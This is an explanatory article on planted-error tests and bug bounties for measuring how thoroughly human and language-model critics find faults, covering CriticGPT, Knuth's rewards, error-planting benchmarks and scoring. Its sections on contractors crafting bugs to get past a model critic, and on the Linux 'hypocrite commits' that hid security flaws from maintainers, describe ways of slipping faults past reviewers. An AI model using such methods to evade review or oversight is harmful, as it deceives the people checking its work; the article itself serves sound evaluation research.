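# Planted errors and bug bounties as measures of how thoroughly people find faults

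## What planted errors and bounties are for

A planted-error test measures how thoroughly someone checks a piece of work. The tester adds faults to a program, a manuscript or a set of accounts, records them, and counts how many a reviewer reports. A bug bounty is a standing offer of a reward for finding faults in work to which nobody has deliberately added any. Software engineers devised the planted-error test around 1970 to estimate how many bugs a program still contained. AI researchers now use it to compare human reviewers with language models that write critiques. A critic is a person or language model that examines a piece of work and reports its faults, and a model critic is a language model in that role.

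These comparisons usually leave open how hard the people were trying. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise computer code, caught more planted bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language of the test, and spent a median of around fifty minutes on each example. But a person can search a lot or a little in fifty minutes. McAleese and colleagues give no rate of pay, mention no bonus for finding a bug, and say that the group does not represent the best that people can do. They also read the human reviews to see why these fell short. The main cause they gave was that contractors working without a model's help made fewer comments, and they ranked gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty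 of some bugs lower. A reviewer may write few comments because she can find nothing more or because she loses nothing by stopping, so it is unclear how much better the contractors would have done with a reason to keep looking.

### Why ordinary work gives no measure of thoroughness

It is hard to judge how thorough a critic is from ordinary reviewing, where no errors have been planted, because the total number of mistakes is unknown. An editor who gets back a manuscript with three mistakes marked cannot tell whether the reader caught three out of three or three out of thirty. A reader who marks nothing may have read a faultless manuscript carefully or skimmed a bad one.

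A second reader can miss many of the faults that the first reader missed. McAleese and colleagues re-examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT had raised a problem and a contractor reviewed the answer with its critique, the contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor working without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Part of that gap must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had raised a problem. Even so, the first contractors clearly missed faults in some answers they rated "flawless", and nobody knows how many more a third review would have found.

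The tester could instead collect real errors that somebody has already found and check whether a new critic finds them too. This gives a total, but a skewed one, because it leaves out any error that everybody has missed. McAleese and colleagues built such a set from bugs that contractors had flagged in ordinary work. Those bugs were easier to catch, and less severe on average, than the ones that other contractors had planted.

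Errors that nobody notices can last for decades. Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, put a program named SPIDERS online in about 2001. Knuth (2026) reports in *Recent News* that a reader has only now found a serious bug in it, with the help of the language model Claude. Until then, nobody could tell from the absence of complaints whether the program was correct or its bugs had gone unnoticed.

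### What planting supplies, and what money supplies

Planting a known number of errors lets a tester calculate what share of them a critic reports. It also provides an answer key. In the CriticGPT work, the contractors who inserted bugs described each one as if they had caught it in code review, and later raters could see these descriptions when they compared critiques. Those raters agreed with one another markedly more often than raters who compared critiques of real, low-rated answers without such a key. McAleese and colleagues had expected comparisons to be harder without a key because raters may struggle to verify an obscure claim or overlook the same fault the critique overlooked, and many unaltered answers contain no serious fault.

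The fraction applies only to the planted errors, though. Native errors, those already in the work, may be easier or harder to find. This worry is as old as the method. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, described a general impression that any debugger would quickly find some errors while others were consistently hard to find, but noted that there was little hard data. Almost fifty years later, McAleese and colleagues still listed the difference between inserted bugs and a model's natural mistakes as a key limitation of their study.

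Knowing how many errors were planted also doesn't show how hard a critic searched. Suppose a critic on flat pay (a fixed sum per hour or per task, whatever she finds) reports two of the four bugs. Her score is 50% whether she searched hard and couldn't find the other two or stopped once she had enough to look diligent.

The usual remedy is a per-error bonus, an added payment for each report the payer accepts, which gives the critic a reason to keep looking after finding the easy faults. The bonus may still fail if it is too small for the time involved or if the critic doubts that anything is left to find. A critic who has nothing to lose by reporting a doubtful find will probably report it, so a bonus can bring more trivial and mistaken complaints along with more real faults.

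Bounty payments alone cannot show how many bugs remain. The bounty programme of curl, a widely used code library, paid $101,020 for 87 reports. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen belöning för buggjakt i Curl* asked how many of those bugs would have gone unnoticed without the money, and the payments alone cannot show that either.

Knuth's books show the same gap even more clearly. He has long rewarded readers for each error they report, and a great many careful people have looked. Yet on his *Recent News* page for 2008, he complained that he had received no feedback on several of the exercises he had worked hardest on. He wrote that either he had got every detail right or readers were avoiding the difficult material, and he feared that the first was far less likely. In 2026 he made the same complaint about newer exercises. He had had hundreds of chances to make mistakes in them, so the most likely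 explanation was that nobody had felt motivated enough to check the finer points. He therefore asks readers to tell him when they have read a given exercise and its answer very carefully and believe it to be "100% correct". This is a clever way to separate readers who looked and found nothing from readers who never looked, but it relies on readers' own word that they read very carefully, which a planted error would test.

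Readers may also stay silent about an error they have found. In *Knuth reward check*, a reader who won one of Knuth's cheques recalls rechecking the report for months before sending it, for fear of looking foolish. That reader had a high reporting threshold, which is the degree of certainty a critic demands before calling something an error. A more timid reader might never have sent the report.

A tester who plants errors and pays critics for finding them knows how many planted errors there are to find and gives the critics a reason to look for them. If the catch rate rises when a bonus is added, with the same errors and similar critics, then critics on flat pay were missing errors they could have found. If the rate doesn't change, critics on flat pay may already have been near their limit, or the bonus may have been too small to matter.

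### The measures in one example

In this example, a tester plants four bugs in a program that turns a spreadsheet of orders into invoices. The program now skips the last order, adds tax twice, counts refunds as sales, and denies the discount to a customer who spends exactly the qualifying amount. A critic reads the code and writes eight comments.

| Kind of comment | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
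| Planted error | 2 | The last order never gets an invoice |
| Native error | 1 | The program crashes on an empty spreadsheet, which the tester did not know |
| Nitpick | 3 | A variable should have a clearer name |
| False alarm | 2 | The program never closes its input file (in fact it does) |

The catch rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of the known errors that the critic reports. Here it is two out of four, or 50%. The crash on an empty spreadsheet is a valid find, but it doesn't count toward the catch rate because nobody knows how many native bugs there are. The critic has caught three of five bugs (60%) if the crash is the only native bug, but three of ten (30%) if there are six.

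Precision is the share of the critic's reports that name a real and significant fault. It is 2/8, or 25%, if only planted bugs count, and 3/8, or 37.5%, if the native bug counts too. The higher figure is fairer because the lower one penalizes the critic for finding a bug that the tester missed. It also takes more work to calculate. The answer key covers only the two comments that match planted bugs, so an adjudicator, the person or process that decides whether to accept a report, has to review the other six.

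A nitpick is true but too trivial to help, while a false alarm (also called a false positive, or a hallucinated bug when the critic is a model) reports a fault that does not exist. Both lower precision, but a false alarm can take more of a reader's time. A reader can dismiss a remark about a variable name in seconds, whereas the claim about the input file sounds serious, and refuting it requires tracing through the code. The line between a nitpick and a significant fault is also a matter of judgement. In the CriticGPT study, raters agreed much better on whether a critique contained the planted bug than on whether it contained nitpicks. An adjudicator who accepted every true comment would put this critic's precision at 6/8, or 75%, so a precision figure means little without the rule for accepting reports.

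Catch rate and precision need to be read together. A second critic who writes only two comments, both about planted bugs, has the same 50% catch rate as the first, but her precision is 100% and her reader has a quarter as much to read. A third who writes fifty indiscriminate comments may well catch all four bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch the real ones. A comparison of catch rates between a terse person and a long-winded model should therefore also include a count of false alarms.

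To count false reports, testers often add a clean control, a piece of work in which they have planted no errors. The control may still contain errors that were already there, so someone has to rule those out before calling a report false.

### Origins

Planting errors was first suggested as a way to estimate how many bugs a program contains. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* credits the suggestion to internal memoranda by Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM. The method was modeled on wildlife surveys, in which biologists release marked animals and see how many turn up in the next catch. For software, the estimate was based on the share of planted bugs that a debugger found. In the 1990s, researchers at medical journals used planted errors to assess reviewers instead, by sending them altered manuscripts and counting the errors they reported.

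The best-known reward for finding errors in print is Knuth's, which dates from the first volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* in 1968. He pays $2.56 per error because, as he explains in *Frequently Asked Questions*, 256 pennies make one hexadecimal (base 16) dollar. He sent real cheques for almost forty years, but bank fraud led him to replace them in 2008 with certificates from an imaginary Bank of San Serriffe. Recipients had cashed only 9 of the first 275 cheques he had sent since the start of 2006. They evidently valued the cheques more as trophies than as money, so the scheme is weak evidence about how money affects effort. Readers with language models now send reports faster than Knuth can read them. He announces in *Moratorium* that he won't look at any report submitted after 25 November 2026 until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. When he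 sampled recent reports at random, the vast majority repeated errors that other readers had already reported.

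## How errors are made and planted

The tester chose the four bugs in the invoice program, and a different four might have given the same critic a catch rate of 25% or 100%. A fair planted error has to be a real error that a careful reader could find from the work alone. It should also resemble the mistakes people make by accident. Testers can apply changes at random from a list, ask an expert to alter a finished document, hire people to write errors that a critic will miss, or have a language model write the errors.

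### Lists and experts

The easiest method is to list small changes, such as swapping two letters or turning a plus sign into a minus, and make them at random places. A tester can put twenty typos into an article this way in a few minutes. Because the places are random, the tester's sense of what is hard to spot doesn't affect where the errors go.

In technical work, many random changes do no damage. Renaming the index of a sum from *i* to *j*, for example, leaves the sum unchanged. Other changes produce obvious nonsense that a reader would take for a misprint. Choosing errors from a fixed list limits the test to errors that the list's writer thought of. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) add in *FLAWS* that such errors may have little to do with a paper's central argument.

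An expert can choose errors that matter to the particular document. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) put ten deliberate errors into each of five published medical papers and gave them to neurology residents (doctors in specialist training) to review. They made the errors by breaking published reporting guidelines, such as CONSORT for randomized trials, and matched them to a syllabus in statistics and research methods, so each error tested a known piece of knowledge. This method takes expert labour, and a reader who knows the guidelines well may find such errors more easily than faults that break no written rule.

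A critic who remembers the original document can find the change without understanding it. Wong and colleagues used papers from 2004 to 2007 because the residents were unlikely to have read them. For language models, Xi and colleagues used papers that first appeared online after January 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the originals in training.

### OpenAI's tampering procedure

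OpenAI paid contractors to hide bugs from a model critic. McAleese and colleagues called this "tampering", and it went as follows:

1. The researchers took questions and answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline, kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and extracted the largest block of code.
2. A contractor edited the code to add a subtle bug.
3. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
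4. The contractor checked that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
5. The same contractor ranked three model critiques of the altered code alongside a "gold critique" made from their own bug descriptions.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, which would be mild even if enforced. If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the bug satisfies the rule with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time satisfies it 87.5% of the time, and one caught nine times in ten still does so 27% of the time. The rule therefore mostly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler for both models and the research team. They replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors wrote many bugs to get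 past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

This screening puts the models at a slight disadvantage in a comparison with people. It favours bugs that a particular model missed, which similar models will tend to miss too, but it didn't require that any person had missed them.

Somebody other than the planter should judge the reports, because in the last step contractors typically rated their own gold critiques more highly than independent raters did. They did occasionally prefer a model's critique, though.

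Hand editing can also leave traces. If the altered lines differ in style from the rest of the code, a critic could pick them out without understanding the bug. To check, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, which is good evidence against crude traces, since a small model could have learned those. Larger classifiers did steadily better, but the test doesn't show whether they understood the code or noticed subtler signs of editing. The critics did not depend on whatever the classifiers used, since they still caught the bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

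### Inserted bugs against natural ones

The inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe than the bugs ChatGPT had made itself and contractors had flagged in ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues inferred the difference in difficulty from human reviews, which raters judged comprehensive more often when the code contained a flagged bug than when it contained an inserted one.

On this evidence, the rate at which people catch inserted bugs underestimates the rate at which they catch everyday ones. The gap may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, the flagged set leaves out the natural bugs that everybody missed, which could be harder to find than any the contractors wrote. Second, the measure mixes how hard a bug is to find with how severe it is. A review counted as comprehensive if it included every clear and severe problem, so a reviewer could miss a mild bug and still pass.

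CriticGPT's catch rate on new inserted bugs overstates how thorough it would be with natural ones, because most of its training data was code with inserted bugs. The version without the later search step learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among inserted bugs. Compared with ChatGPT, it did better on inserted bugs than on flagged ones. The contractors who reviewed code had no comparable training on the kinds of bugs people tend to insert, so a test on inserted bugs probably overstates CriticGPT's lead over them on everyday bugs.

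Training on inserted bugs still helped critics find natural ones. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both kinds of bug, according to automated evaluations with GPT-4. CriticGPT also had higher precision and a higher catch rate on flagged bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. The researchers suggested that models might insert the bugs in future, since the results could plausibly be closer to the bugs models make by accident.

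### Errors written by language models

Several groups have since used language models to plant errors in research papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted four types of error in 74 papers from the online archive arXiv. The papers came from eight subject classes, some theoretical, such as mathematics and computational complexity, and others empirical, such as genomics and econometrics.

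| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface | A plus sign becomes a minus sign |
| Claim | A theorem about continuous functions on a compact set loses the word "compact" |
| Logic | A proof covers only positive *x* but concludes that the result holds for every *x* |
| Experimental | The paper calls a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence against the null hypothesis |

Construction had five stages:

- **Extract.** An ordinary program, with no language model, found equations, theorems, proofs and paragraphs that could hold an error, and marked which types suited each.
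- **Generate.** Google's Gemini-3 Flash Preview chose among these places, wrote the altered text and explained how a careful reader could recognize the error from the paper alone.
- **Validate.** A structural check threw out changes that left the text identical, overlapped another change or broke the paper's formatting code.
- **Verify.** Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a checklist. It asked whether the altered passage was well formed, whether there was anything definite to judge it against, whether the change contradicted that evidence, and whether it was merely a typo or cosmetic.
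- **Inject.** A program put the surviving errors into the paper.

The verification stage dealt with the main weakness of random changes. For instance, the verifier kept an altered number only if it found that the number disagreed with the same quantity elsewhere, and kept an altered definition only if the change undermined a later use of the definition.

In the second stage, the generator could favour certain places, so Nguyen and colleagues compared its choices with random selection from the same candidates. In 43% of runs it altered every candidate, which left no choice to compare. In the rest it altered longer equations more often, changing 44% of the longest quarter and 22% of the shortest. These preferences are modest, but they concern only where the errors went, and the model also worded each error itself.

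The corrupted papers contain far more errors than a normal paper would. Nguyen and colleagues planted 3,365 errors, with a median of 46 per paper, and put all of a paper's errors into one copy. A critic who stops after ten comments will miss most of them, however good the comments are. A person who has found six blatant errors by the third page will also read the rest more suspiciously than usual.

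Xi and colleagues instead planted one error in each copy of a paper, targeting the paper's argument. They started with 623 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately listed each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, altered one or more passages so that the claim no longer held.

Each model then filtered its own errors. It first removed about 1% as invalid, for instance because the new text disclosed the mistake or only restated a limitation that the paper already had. It next judged whether each error was too easy. Finally, a fresh copy of the model was told that the altered paper contained an error and read it, and the researchers discarded any error it found.

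About 5% of GPT 5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 survived these filters and the last step of turning the altered files into readable papers. Most of the difference came from how many errors each model rejected as too easy, which was about 81% of GPT 5's remaining errors and about 16% of Gemini's. When the models searched for the errors that were left, both found roughly half. GPT 5's surviving errors were harder for other models to find, but Xi and colleagues could not tell whether GPT 5 wrote subtler errors or just filtered more strictly.

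Discarding every error that a model finds also lowers that model's later score on the errors it planted, much as OpenAI's screening did. Xi and colleagues therefore ranked the models without counting results where a model searched for errors it had planted itself.

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, covered a wider range of faults with SPECS, a benchmark they built to test the system that wrote AI reviews for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. SPECS is named after the five aspects of a paper that the errors damage: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. GPT-5.4 made 783 alterations to 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Automatic checks accepted an alteration if the text it replaced was at the stated place in the source file and the altered paper still compiled into a readable document. These checks confirm that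 the edit worked, but not that it created an error.

### Whether a planted error is an error

All three groups had people check a sample of the finished errors.

| Benchmark | Model that wrote the errors | Errors checked | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT 5 | 59 | 57 (97%) |
| Xi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 53 (90%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemini-3 Flash Preview | 40 | 33 (82.5%) |
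| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 35 | 22 (63%) |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the checkers used different criteria. Xi and colleagues asked whether the alteration was a valid scientific error. Biswas and colleagues set a higher bar, asking whether a peer reviewer ought to point it out. Their two checkers agreed that nine of the 35 alterations were too minor to mention and disagreed about four more. Both checkers accepted six of the seven correctness errors, but only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors.

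At least nine in ten of the checked errors in Xi and colleagues' benchmark were real, so their filters did not let in false errors on a large scale. This was a risk because the filters kept only errors that a model failed to find, and a model may miss a supposed error because it is subtle or because it is not an error at all.

In the sample from Nguyen and colleagues, one of the researchers judged two alterations not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. Some failures were mechanical, such as when the program replaced only part of the number 5 × 10⁻⁶ and left a garbled expression with two exponents. In others, the new statement lacked support but nothing in the paper clearly contradicted it. The checker also saw the original text and the generator's explanation. These made it easier to confirm that an error existed, but the check doesn't show that a reader without them could have found it.

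Invalid errors limit how high a good reviewer can score. If 63% of SPECS errors deserve a mention, an ideal reviewer who ignores trivia would score about 63%. Someone could score higher by complaining about everything, so the test would reward nitpicking. The 63% figure comes from checking only 35 errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 77%. A tester can avoid the problem by having people check every planted error before the test, which is practical for fifty errors but slow for thousands.

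Even a valid error can favour one kind of critic. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that write and verify errors may share blind spots with the models that look for them. The planted errors would then tend to be mistakes that models readily notice, so a model's catch rate would overstate how well it finds the errors that matter to experts, and a comparison with people would favour the models. OpenAI's contractors avoided this problem by writing the bugs themselves, but their bugs differed from the errors models naturally make.

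### Consent, removal and the Linux case

A reviewer who knows that a document contains planted errors may read it more carefully than usual. This doesn't matter if the tester wants to know how much reviewers can find, but it spoils a test of how carefully they normally read. That is the main argument for testing reviewers without telling them. The argument against it is that the tester uses reviewers' time and may damage their reputations without asking. One compromise is to get their consent to occasional tests in advance, without saying which documents are tests, and to explain everything afterwards.

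Wong and colleagues obtained written consent from every resident, and the ethics board at each hospital or university either approved the study or exempted it as educational research. They also got permission from the journal and the papers' corresponding authors. This second kind of consent is easy to forget, but it matters because an altered paper attributes mistakes to people who never made them.

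Removing planted errors is simple when the tester alters only a copy, as in the benchmarks above, because the original stays intact. The copies still need clear labels so that nobody mistakes them for the real paper. Planting errors in live work is riskier because the tester has to reverse each change before anyone relies on it, and a reviewer who approves the work may put it into use at once.

The best-known case of covert planting in live work involved the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota emailed small changes to the maintainers who review kernel contributions, without telling them it was an experiment. Each change appeared to fix a minor fault but was meant to supply a missing condition for a security hole. Wu and Lu called these changes "hypocrite commits" and described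 them in a paper for the 2021 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They said that whenever a maintainer approved a flawed change, they immediately pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct version, so that no planted bug would enter the kernel. They had not sought ethical approval at the start because they did not consider the work research on people, and the university's ethics board later agreed.

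Many kernel developers saw it differently. In April 2021 another member of Lu's group submitted a batch of faulty changes, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, took them for a new round of the experiment. The group denied this. Kroah-Hartman said he would reject all contributions from the university and proposed to undo 190 earlier ones. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper.

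Wu and Lu's plan for removing the bugs covered only the changes they had planted. Once the maintainers learned of the deception, they also stopped trusting the university's honest contributions. Volunteers had to re-examine 435 of those and found the great majority to be sound. Wu and Lu could have avoided much of this by asking the project's leaders for permission without telling individual reviewers. A leader who knew of the test could have stopped any planted bug from going further and vouched for the university's other work.

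## How a critic's reports are scored

After a planted-error test, the tester has to decide which of the critic's comments match errors she planted and how to judge the others.

### Matching comments to planted errors

The simplest rule gives credit for any comment on the right line. A program can apply it, but critics can get credit by luck. Suppose the critic of the invoice program missed the bug in the discount rule but suggested renaming a variable on the same line. She would get credit for the bug, and her catch rate would rise from 50% to 75%. A critic who described the fault perfectly but attached the comment to the line that prints the price would get no credit. A rule based on the explanation gets both cases right, but someone has to read the comments.

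Nguyen and colleagues first check a comment's location, then its explanation. A comment passes the first check if the altered text covers at least 75% of the passage the comment quotes, or if the quoted passage covers at least 75% of the altered text. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the comment's explanation fits the planted error, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a catch. They varied the 75% threshold for 58 errors in mathematics papers that Claude Opus 4.7 had reviewed, to see how much it mattered.

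| Overlap required | Comment-error pairs that passed | Errors caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 377 | 27 | 46.6% |
| 75% | 138 | 25 | 43.1% |
| 100% | 78 | 23 | 39.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 75% to 50% nearly tripled the number of pairs but added only two catches. Most of the extra pairs were apparently near misses, and a rule based on location alone would have accepted them all. The 100% threshold missed some catches because reviewers sometimes paraphrase the text they criticize.

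A scorer who searches for exact words can miss an error that the critic reported in different words. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) planted false facts in source passages and had language models check answers based on those passages. When a model reported an error, it pointed to one of the right passages 94% to 98.5% of the time, depending on which models wrote and checked the answer. Its description contained the planted wording only 71% to 84% of the time.

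A bug report's location and wording can both mislead when the bug has effects far from its cause. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with the bugs that maintainers fix, therefore matches bugs by cause. Two reports match if fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other. A language model applied this rule five times to a set with 67 true matches. In each run, it found 65 or 66 of them and wrongly matched at most one other pair.

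Language models also agree well with each other on this task. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so the researchers checked 25 of the shared verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. They also checked 25 disagreements and sided with Opus in 21 and Sonnet in four.

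The tester also needs a rule for repeated and vague comments. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) lets each comment match at most one planted error and credits each error at most once. A critic then gains nothing by reporting the same bug three times, and can't get credit for four bugs with one vague comment such as "the totals look wrong".

Comparing the number of comments with the number of errors is a poor substitute for matching comments to errors, because a critic can report the right number without finding the right errors. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure of whether it reported the right number of errors. When the prompt disclosed that number, the score rose to almost 1, but the model's score for overlap with the actual errors rose only from 0.36 to 0.38.

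### OpenAI's rating form

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues had contractors score the critiques. Each contractor saw a description of the known bug and four critiques of the same code, without knowing who or what had written each critique. The contractor then rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions. On the first five, a 4 meant "I'm unsure".

| Question | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
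|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned all |
| Does it have at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | Worst | Best |

Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the work. To compare critics, the researchers looked at which critique scored higher within each set of four, because ratings were more consistent within a set than across sets. A critique that scored 2 for comprehensiveness beat one that scored 1, although both scores are poor, so the preference rates show only which critic did better.

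Raters agreed much more on whether a critique caught the known bug than on the other questions. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the question being more objective. The rater has a description of the bug and only has to look for it in the critique. To judge whether the critique missed other severe problems, she has to find those problems herself. To spot fake problems, she has to check every claim, and what counts as a nitpick is partly a matter of taste.

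The study's catch rates are therefore more reliable than its nitpick rates, which underlie its finding that models nitpick more than people. Random disagreement among raters would mostly make real differences between critics harder to detect. A shared bias is a bigger problem because it can shift the result without lowering agreement. For example, if most raters trust confident comments, they'll agree while accepting the same fake problems as real.

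The questions about nitpicks and fake problems also penalize longer critiques, because a single instance is enough for a "yes." Suppose each comment has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two comments then has a 19% chance of containing a fake problem, and one with eight has a 57% chance, even though the critics are equally accurate. Reporting the number of false comments alongside the total would distinguish critics who are wrong more often from those who just make more comments.

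### Comments that match nothing

The most serious scoring mistake is to count every comment that matches no planted error as a false alarm. Some of these comments describe native errors, which were there before planting, and others are nitpicks. Some benchmarks do this by design. *PROBE* defines precision as the share of findings that match its list of known bugs, so a correct report of an unlisted bug lowers the score. Song also counts correct reports of native errors as false positives.

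Selvam and Ghosh checked how often apparent false alarms were really false. They started with questions that came with source passages. For each question, a GPT, Grok or Gemini model changed one fact in the passages, and one model from each of these families wrote an answer from the altered version. The same three models then acted as critics, comparing each answer with the original passages and reporting any factual error. The answer key recorded only whether an answer had repeated the planted falsehood. If a critic reported an error in an answer that had not repeated it, the automatic scoring counted a false positive.

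A human adjudicator then reviewed 25 of these apparent false positives:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The critic had found a different, valid error | 22 |
| The answer had repeated the planted falsehood, and the key was wrong | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| Proven false alarm | 0 |

In one case, an answer about lease accounting avoided the planted falsehood but credited a rule to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, while the source credited it to the Financial Accounting Standards Board. The critic was right to object, but the key didn't list this error.

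The correction could raise precision substantially. Across the 275 questions in the main analysis, automatic scoring counted 1,139 reports as correct and 209 as false positives, for a precision of 84.5%. If 22 in 25 of those false positives were valid, precision would be about 98%. This is only an illustration, because Selvam and Ghosh chose cases to learn why the false positives arose, not to estimate how common each kind was. They also relied on one adjudicator. Even if a random sample of 25 contained no false alarms, the true rate of false alarms could be up to about 12%.

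The share of valid errors could easily be lower in other work. Fifteen of the 25 cases involved refusals or answers that said the passages conflicted. An answer could truthfully report a conflict in the altered passages that did not exist in the originals, so the planting probably produced some of the "other" errors. A single bug planted in a program wouldn't usually have this effect. Still, the audit shows that a tester cannot assume an unmatched comment is false.

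Several groups avoid the mistake by not reporting precision. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, omits it because a comment outside the reference list may still raise a valid concern. Nguyen and colleagues omit it too, since only experts could separate faults already in a paper from false alarms. This is honest, but it means a critic who comments on everything is not penalized. It would be better to have experts check a random sample of each critic's unmatched comments, which takes less work than checking all of them and still gives an estimate of precision.

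Agreement between critics doesn't prove that a reported problem is real. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compares 20 code-review tools on 50 proposed changes to software, using a list of 136 known issues. When several tools report the same unlisted problem, it may well be real, but the tools may also share a mistaken habit from similar training. The list may also contain items that don't belong there. Six of the listed issues, which no tool reported, could be very hard to find or too trivial to mention. The paper calls for a clearer line between real issues and matters of style, because a tool that applies a different standard for what is worth reporting will otherwise lose points.

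Scorers need testing too. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested the scorer used in an experiment on AI code review by giving it a mix of real and invented claims. It rejected all 12 invented claims and kept 11 of the 12 real ones, and it did not reject the remaining one outright. This is reassuring, but 12 invented claims are a small test, and Kwon puts the lower limit on the share the scorer can catch at 75%.

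### Clean controls

The number of complaints a critic makes about a clean control depends on her accuracy and on her reporting threshold, which payment can shift. A control should look just like the altered documents, because a critic who recognizes a control may relax.

A control is especially useful when it is the original version of the altered document. The tester gives the original to some critics and the altered version to others, or uses a fresh session of a model for each, because a critic who sees both can look for the difference. Suppose 30% of critics object to the discount rule in the altered invoice program, but 25% also object to it in the original, where it is correct. Most of the apparent catches would then be complaints that critics make anyway.

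A control can contain native errors, as some of the ChatGPT answers rated "flawless" did. So can a program that passes its tests. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model critic flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed all their hidden tests (13.3%). The researchers declined to call these false alarms because tests may not cover all of a program's behaviour, but they also had no evidence that the flags were right.

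Someone should therefore check every complaint about a control before the tester scores it. Carefully reviewing the controls before the test helps but can't guarantee that they are free of errors. If critics keep finding native errors in a control, the tester can add these to the answer key and rescore every critic against the longer key.

### Weighting by severity and frequency

A plain catch rate counts a crash and a rounding slip equally. To reflect severity, the tester can assign each planted error a weight, then divide the total weight of the errors caught by the total weight of all the planted errors. Suppose three of the invoice bugs have a weight of 5, because they affect many orders, and the discount bug has a weight of 1. A critic who catches two of the serious bugs scores 10/16, or 62.5%. A critic who catches one serious bug and the discount bug scores 6/16, or 37.5%. Both have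 a plain catch rate of 50%.

The mix of severe and mild errors also affects the unweighted catch rate. All four review agents in *CR-Bench* (2026), another code-review benchmark, caught high-severity defects more often than milder ones. A tester could therefore raise their catch rates by planting more severe errors, or lower them by planting more mild ones. Testers should fix any weights before anyone sees the results, because they could otherwise easily choose weights that favour a preferred critic.

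Weights can also correct for an unnatural mix of errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of 100 errors planted in papers, recommends weighting each type of error by how often it occurs in a random sample of real papers. If misread tables are ten times as common as reversed signs, a critic's performance on misread tables should count ten times as much. Nobody knows the true frequencies, because people have to find natural errors before they can count them. The paper suggests starting from the errors that the best review systems find and adjusting for how often those systems miss each type, which requires an estimate of how many errors remain undiscovered.

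### Estimating the errors that remain

Seeding gives such an estimate. Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in a manuscript, and a reviewer finds 12 of them and 9 native errors. She has caught 12/20, or 60%, of the planted errors. If she caught the same share of native errors, then 9 is 60% of the total:

native errors ≈ 9 × 20/12 = 15

About six native errors would remain, assuming planted and native errors are equally easy to find. There would be only about 11 native errors in total if they are easier to find and she caught 80% of them, or 20 if they are harder and she caught 45%. Seeding will give too high an estimate if planted errors are generally harder to find than native ones, as the CriticGPT study suggested, though native errors that everyone misses could bias it the other way.

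Another method needs no planting, only two reviewers. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits it to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it in 1975. If one reader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists, the total is roughly *ab*/*c*. With 12 errors on one list, 10 on the other and 6 on both:

total errors ≈ 12 × 10/6 = 20

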